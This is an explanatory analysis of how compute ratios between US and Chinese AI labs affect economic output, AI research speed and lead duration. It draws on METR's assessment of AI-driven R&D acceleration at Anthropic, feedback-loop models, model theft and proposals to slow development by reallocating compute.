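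Heim describes AI systems as virtual employees. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. The chart in RAND's reprint shows a smaller ratio of 6.4 to 1, with the United States at 77% of compute and China at 12%. That is close to the 6.2 to 1 that Pilz and Khan project for leading developers by memory bandwidth.

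The prediction of equal models was too optimistic about China, given the lag of several months that Epoch AI and CAISI have measured since. Heim's argument about quantity doesn't depend on it. *GATE* has the same relationship as an equation:

AI workers on a task = compute assigned to the task / compute that one worker needs

The number of AI workers a developer can run grows in proportion to its compute, not logarithmically. A leader with three times the compute can run three times as many workers, or more if its models also need less compute for the same work.

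Bottlenecks limit how much those workers add to output. Suppose two economies have each automated 40% of tasks, and the follower runs as many AI workers as it has human ones. With GATE's default settings and a fixed stock of buildings and machines, a leader with three times as many AI workers produces 21% more than the follower, and one with ten times as many produces 36% more. Even an unlimited number would add only about 51%, because people still have to do the other 60% of tasks. If both economies have automated 80% of tasks, the leader produces 57% more with three times as many AI workers and 180% more with ten times as many.

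Evidence on short-run demand supports the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts a model's price by 10%, the number of tokens it sells rises by slightly more than 10%. If the whole market responded like this, a country that sold ten times as many tokens would earn only slightly more total revenue. The extra tokens would probably be worth more over several years, as companies reorganise around cheap AI labour.

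Heim's argument is strongest for work that many AI systems can do in parallel without waiting for people, such as searching for software flaws and some AI research. Fogelson and colleagues list the number of targets an attacker can reach as one of the quantities with no ceiling. An attacker with ten times the compute and an equally good model can attack ten times as many networks at once.

### When a threefold margin is minor

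If the leader has three times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and effective compute grows 15x a year, the follower is about five months behind. The leader's time horizon is about 1.6 times as long as the follower's. Whether this gap matters depends on what both sides want to do with their models.

The margin matters little economically when both models can already do the job. On a task that the leader completes 99% of the time, the follower succeeds 98% of the time, and a customer who wants a letter translated will choose the cheaper model. The margin also matters little when companies are slow to adopt new models. A five-month lead gives the leader's economy no advantage if its companies take five months longer than the follower's to adopt a new model.

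Some military uses are similar. Once a model can find every airfield in satellite images, its owner has little reason to want a better one for that job. An attacker also has little reason to improve a dangerous ability that does most of its harm as soon as the attacker has it, such as reproducing a known software flaw. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that as long as a rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving, compute controls can only delay its access to bounded abilities. That delay may still be useful if defenders need the time.

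A gap of one percentage point between two models' scores can decide the outcome when they work against each other. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, some much harder to find than others. A defender whose model finds 98% of them repairs 196. An attacker with three times the compute finds 99%, or 198, and can exploit the two that the defender missed. If the defender has the threefold advantage instead, it repairs every flaw the attacker can find. Real attackers and defenders need partly different skills, so the better general model won't always win.

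The margin is also large for long projects near the limit of what models can do, for contracts that go only to the best model, and for work where three times as many AI workers produce three times as much.

The value of a five-month lead to a whole economy depends on how fast AI makes the economy grow. If output grows 3% a year, a country that is five months behind produces about 1.2% less than it would at the frontier, which is hard to notice. At 30% a year, it produces about 10% less. Both figures assume the lead stays at five months, but it may widen if the leader's better models also speed up its research.

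## Compute and research speed when AI does the research

Developers find better methods by running experiments, and their AI models do a growing share of that work. Extra compute therefore speeds up research as well as allowing larger training runs. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading US lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, if both had equally capable AI. The 1.9 is a research speed ratio, which is the speed of one developer's AI research divided by that of another's.

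### From a compute ratio to a speed ratio

Parrack's two figures fit a square-root rule:

research speed ratio = R^0.5

Here R is the ratio of compute available for research, and research speed scales with the square root of R. With 3.5 times the compute, research is 1.87 times as fast. With four times the compute it is twice as fast, and with ten times, 3.2 times as fast.

A formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helps explain the exponent. As Tadepalli (2026) describes it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*,

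speed of software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Human or AI labour produces ideas and the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. Progress is 1.46 times as fast if labour alone doubles, 1.37 times as fast if research compute alone doubles, and twice as fast if both double.

If two labs have equally good human researchers and AI does little of the work, a lab with five times the other's compute can run more experiments but has no more ideas to test. Its research is therefore about 2.1 times as fast (5^0.45).

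If AI does all the research, compute also determines how many AI researchers each lab can run. But five times as many researchers are worth less than researchers who work five times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If the value of parallel researchers rises with the square root of their number, the exponent becomes

0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725

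and five times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. The figure could be about 3.5 if experiments matter more once AI supplies plenty of ideas.

| Compute ratio | Human researchers (0.45) | Parrack's figures (0.5) | AI does all the research (0.725) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6x | 1.7x | 2.2x |
| 3.5 | 1.8x | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| 5 | 2.1x | 2.2x | 3.2x |
| 10 | 2.8x | 3.2x | 5.3x |

Parrack's estimate is near the low end, even though it includes the effects of both additional experiments and additional AI researchers. The exponents are modelling assumptions, so the table is more useful for showing how much the speed ratio depends on them than for establishing its true value.

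AI Futures Project has modelled the opposite case, in which labour grows and compute stays the same. In its model, AI increases the pool of research talent 1,000-fold, and each AI researcher is as productive as the best humans. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for compute to test their ideas. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.47 for talent, close to Greenblatt's 0.55.

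AI Futures Project uses this result to argue that a Chinese talent advantage of 2x to 4x would barely matter. But if the exponent of 0.47 also holds for small advantages, four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast, enough to cancel the compute edge in Parrack's example. So the conclusion depends on the group's other two arguments, that the United States probably has no shortage of talent and that methods leak quickly between countries.

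It also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Under a formula like Greenblatt's, a company gets the fastest progress for its money by splitting its budget between compute and labour in proportion to their exponents. OpenAI's budget would then imply a labour exponent of only 0.14, so 1,000 times the talent would make progress less than three times as fast. But much of OpenAI's compute serves customers or trains finished models, so its budget is a poor guide to what limits research.

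### How a lead changes when research speeds up

When both sides' methods improve faster, a fixed compute ratio is worth fewer months. With raw compute growing 4.2x a year and shared methods improving 3x, a tenfold ratio gives a lead of 11 months. Suppose AI then makes methods improve five times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so that five years of progress, or a 243-fold gain, arrives in one. The lead becomes

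ln(10) / (ln(4.2) + ln(243)) = 0.33 years, or 4 months

When AI speeds up research, a given compute ratio produces the same capability gap but a shorter lead in time. The lead from a threefold ratio falls from five months to two. At the 25-fold speed in AI Futures Project's extreme case, a tenfold ratio would give a lead of about four weeks.

A difference in research speed has the opposite effect. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and then advances 1.9 times as fast as the follower. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as the follower would make in 22.8 months, while the follower makes 12 months' worth. Measured at the follower's speed, the gap grows from 7 months to 17.8.

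| Time since the leader sped up | Catch-up time at the follower's speed | Look-back lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 7 months |
| One year | 18 months | 9 months |
| Two years | 29 months | 15 months |

After a year, the follower needs another 18 months to reach the leader's present capability, but the leader had the follower's capability only nine months ago. Measuring the lead by release dates would give nine months, half the time the follower needs.

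A research advantage speeds up only the improvement of methods, whereas the table assumes that the leader is 1.9 times as fast in everything. If raw compute grows 4.2x a year on both sides and the follower's methods improve 3x a year, the leader's methods improve 3^1.9, or about 8x. The leader's effective compute then grows 34x a year, compared with 12.6x for the follower, and after one year the seven-month gap has grown to just under 12 months. It would approach 18 months only if better methods accounted for nearly all of the progress.

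A follower's capability gap can grow even if its lag in time stays constant. If the frontier gains 15 points a year on a capability index, a follower seven months behind trails by about 9 points. If the frontier speeds up to 30 points a year and the follower is still seven months behind, it trails by 17.5 points. At the 4 points per unit of ln(compute) measured for Llama models, the gap in effective compute grows from ninefold to 80-fold. To keep its lag at seven months, the follower has to double its own pace seven months after the leader did.

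### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

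The estimate relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

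METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet contributing very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, so people were still directing the research.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Its stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, Anthropic expects its methods to be valuable to rivals, which is relevant to how long a research lead can last.

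The result surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

### How much faster the researchers work

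Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Suppose raw compute and better methods each normally supply half of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. If raw compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better methods, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labour, so this range requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour.

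That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and each new improvement then takes more work. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's research labour worth about ten times as much as it would be without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher thinks, codes and holds meetings ten times as fast, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of uplift "serial labor acceleration". It judged even a fourfold uplift very unlikely for Anthropic's models at the time.

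Code output is a rougher check. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that this implies an uplift of more than two if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Coding is only part of research, and AI may write longer code than people do. The figure is evidence of a substantial uplift, but it doesn't show that the uplift is as high as ten.

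Better AI models can speed up a lab's research, which adds to the effect of a compute advantage and can lengthen the lab's lead. Parrack's research speed ratio of 1.9 assumes that both labs have equally capable models. Suppose instead that the leader's models make its researchers ten times as fast and the follower's make theirs five times as fast. If research speed grows with the square root of labour, this difference multiplies the ratio by another 1.4, raising it to about 2.6.

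### Whether reinforcement learning explains the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, on the running comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled. Each company sped up once, so the explanation may be that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

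If that is right, Anthropic's recent pace reflects a one-time gain that other developers can also make, and it is weak evidence about whether a lead will keep growing. This explanation would also fit the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, since OpenAI had already sped up.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its pace changed. For the explanation to hold, the company must have waited until later that year to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Its pretraining loss, which doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, has also fallen faster recently.

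METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both explanations could be partly right, since reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance may have sustained it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for the later part, so the question can't be settled from public evidence.

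A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, suggests a way to test whether late reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's fast progress. It estimated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning would take up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer expand it so easily. If Anthropic's progress stays fast well into 2027 without a jump in training compute, the explanation will be much less convincing.

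It is also uncertain which pattern the data follow. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart, where the recent trend is about 29 points a year. A one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are compatible with a jump and no later acceleration. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

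Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but attributes less of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

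METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a lab can run more experiments without enlarging its training runs. If Tadepalli is right, a developer with good AI researchers but few chips would benefit much less from those researchers than Anthropic did.

### Whether the advantage compounds

A research lead could grow by itself if better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

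The METR assessment makes Davidson much more confident about the first stage, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have added a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence about the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back even excellent AI researchers. Davidson thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest form of this bottleneck, because labour grew faster but compute did not. But if Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute, as Tadepalli suggests, the doubling is poor evidence against a bottleneck.

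Davidson is only slightly more optimistic about the third stage than before. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which brought large gains relative to the effort companies put into it. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much new labour should therefore conclude that each unit of effort produced more progress than expected.

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress can include this loop. Let A again be algorithmic efficiency. Then

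growth rate of A = k × S × A^φ / A^β

S is the research effort that compute and human staff provide. The exponent φ measures how strongly better methods increase research effort by improving the AI. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A leader with 3.5 times the follower's compute has about 1.9 times the follower's S.

If φ equals β, the two effects cancel. The leader's methods then keep improving 1.9 times as fast, and the gap grows by the same amount every year.

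If φ is smaller than β, the leader slows down as it moves ahead, because it has already found the easier ideas. As long as research inputs grow equally fast on both sides, the ratio between their methods settles at

1.9^(1 / (β − φ))

When effective compute grows 12.6x a year, having 3.5 times the training compute gives the leader a six-month lead. With β − φ = 1, the leader's methods also end up 1.9 times as efficient, which extends the lead to nine months. With β − φ = 0.5, they end up 3.6 times as efficient, and the lead is 12 months. So even without any copying, a lasting advantage in research resources may only double the lead.

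If φ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one. Progress then accelerates even with fixed compute, and a small initial lead grows faster and faster. Many AI researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year.

Davidson thinks the evidence is still inconclusive. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a year without a bottleneck would not show that the loop can sustain itself for longer.

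Some methods also work well only in large training runs, which could weaken the loop if compute stopped growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a method that saves 10% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 75% at 10²⁵. A company that compared old and new methods only at today's scale would credit the whole saving to research, although much of it came from the larger run. Davidson guesses that the error is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time.

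When compute for experiments is scarce, better AI researchers can't test all their ideas, which weakens the feedback loop for both the leader and the follower. Scarcity also makes each additional chip more valuable, and the leader has more chips. A tight bottleneck would therefore make a runaway lead less likely, but it would also make it harder for a follower to compensate with talent.

If AI took over all research without compounding, Davidson would still expect progress to become two to three times as fast. At that pace, an 11-month lead from a tenfold compute ratio would shrink to between four and six months if both sides got the same boost and shared their methods.

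### Copying and theft

Faster research extends a lead only if the follower can't quickly get the results. According to AI Futures Project, the major companies in the United States and China are within about a year of each other because methods leak.

Suppose the leader's methods improve 8x a year, as in the example above, but every improvement reaches the follower six months later. The follower's methods then also improve 8x a year, with a six-month delay. With 3.5 times the follower's compute, the leader is ahead by

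(ln(3.5) + 0.5 × ln(8)) / ln(4.2 × 8) = 0.65 years, or about eight months

Doing research 1.9 times as fast doesn't lengthen that lead in months. If the leader's methods improved only 3x a year, the same delay would give a lead of eight and a half months. Faster research does widen the capability gap, because the leader makes more progress in eight months.

The calculation assumes that the delay stays at six months, but it may change. It may grow because a company whose methods become obsolete in weeks has less reason to publish them, and can use its best models internally before outsiders can study or distil them. It may shrink if AI systems help the follower work out how a rival's model operates. Tighter security can also drive researchers away. AI Futures Project expects many would quit if their employers isolated them on a military base without phones.

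Stealing a finished model is quicker than copying the methods behind it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and says US labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. But a follower that stole the leader's best model would still have fewer chips for research. Parrack's 1.9x ratio would then apply, because both sides would have equally capable AI. If the ratio held for overall progress, the leader would regain a seven-month lead, measured at the follower's speed, in about eight months. If it held only for research on methods, this would take about a year and a half. A follower that stole a new model every few months could keep the gap small as long as the thefts succeeded.

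### If the leader slows down

A leader could also use its compute advantage to slow down safely. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to slow the pace of improvement so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Parrack argues that the United States is far enough ahead to do this, because its lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

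Under the square-root rule, a lab with 3.5 times its rival's research compute needs 29% of that compute to match the rival's speed, if their AI is equally good. It could put the rest into safety, security or serving customers. If it kept twice the rival's research compute, it would still advance 1.4 times as fast. Parrack adds that a slower pace might matter little overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

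Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, that auditors check the figures, and that companies shift compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research uses 64% of a company's compute. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

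Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. By the square-root rule, research slows to about half its speed. If a Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute kept using 64% of it for research, the American lab would have 0.82 times as much research compute as the Chinese lab and would advance about 0.9 times as fast. It would lose little more than a month of its lead each year, which supports Parrack's claim that a slowdown is tolerable.

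The cap would shrink the American lead faster if China pooled its compute, an objection Parrack also considers. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a national Chinese project. Under the same cap, the American company would advance 0.6 to 0.7 times as fast as the Chinese project and lose four to five months of its lead each year. A seven-month lead would be gone in less than two years, and sooner if the Chinese project had access to the American company's methods.

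Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* that Washington would have to secure reciprocal restraint from China. If both sides limited research to the same share of their compute, both would slow down, but their compute ratio would still be 3.5 and their research speed ratio 1.9.
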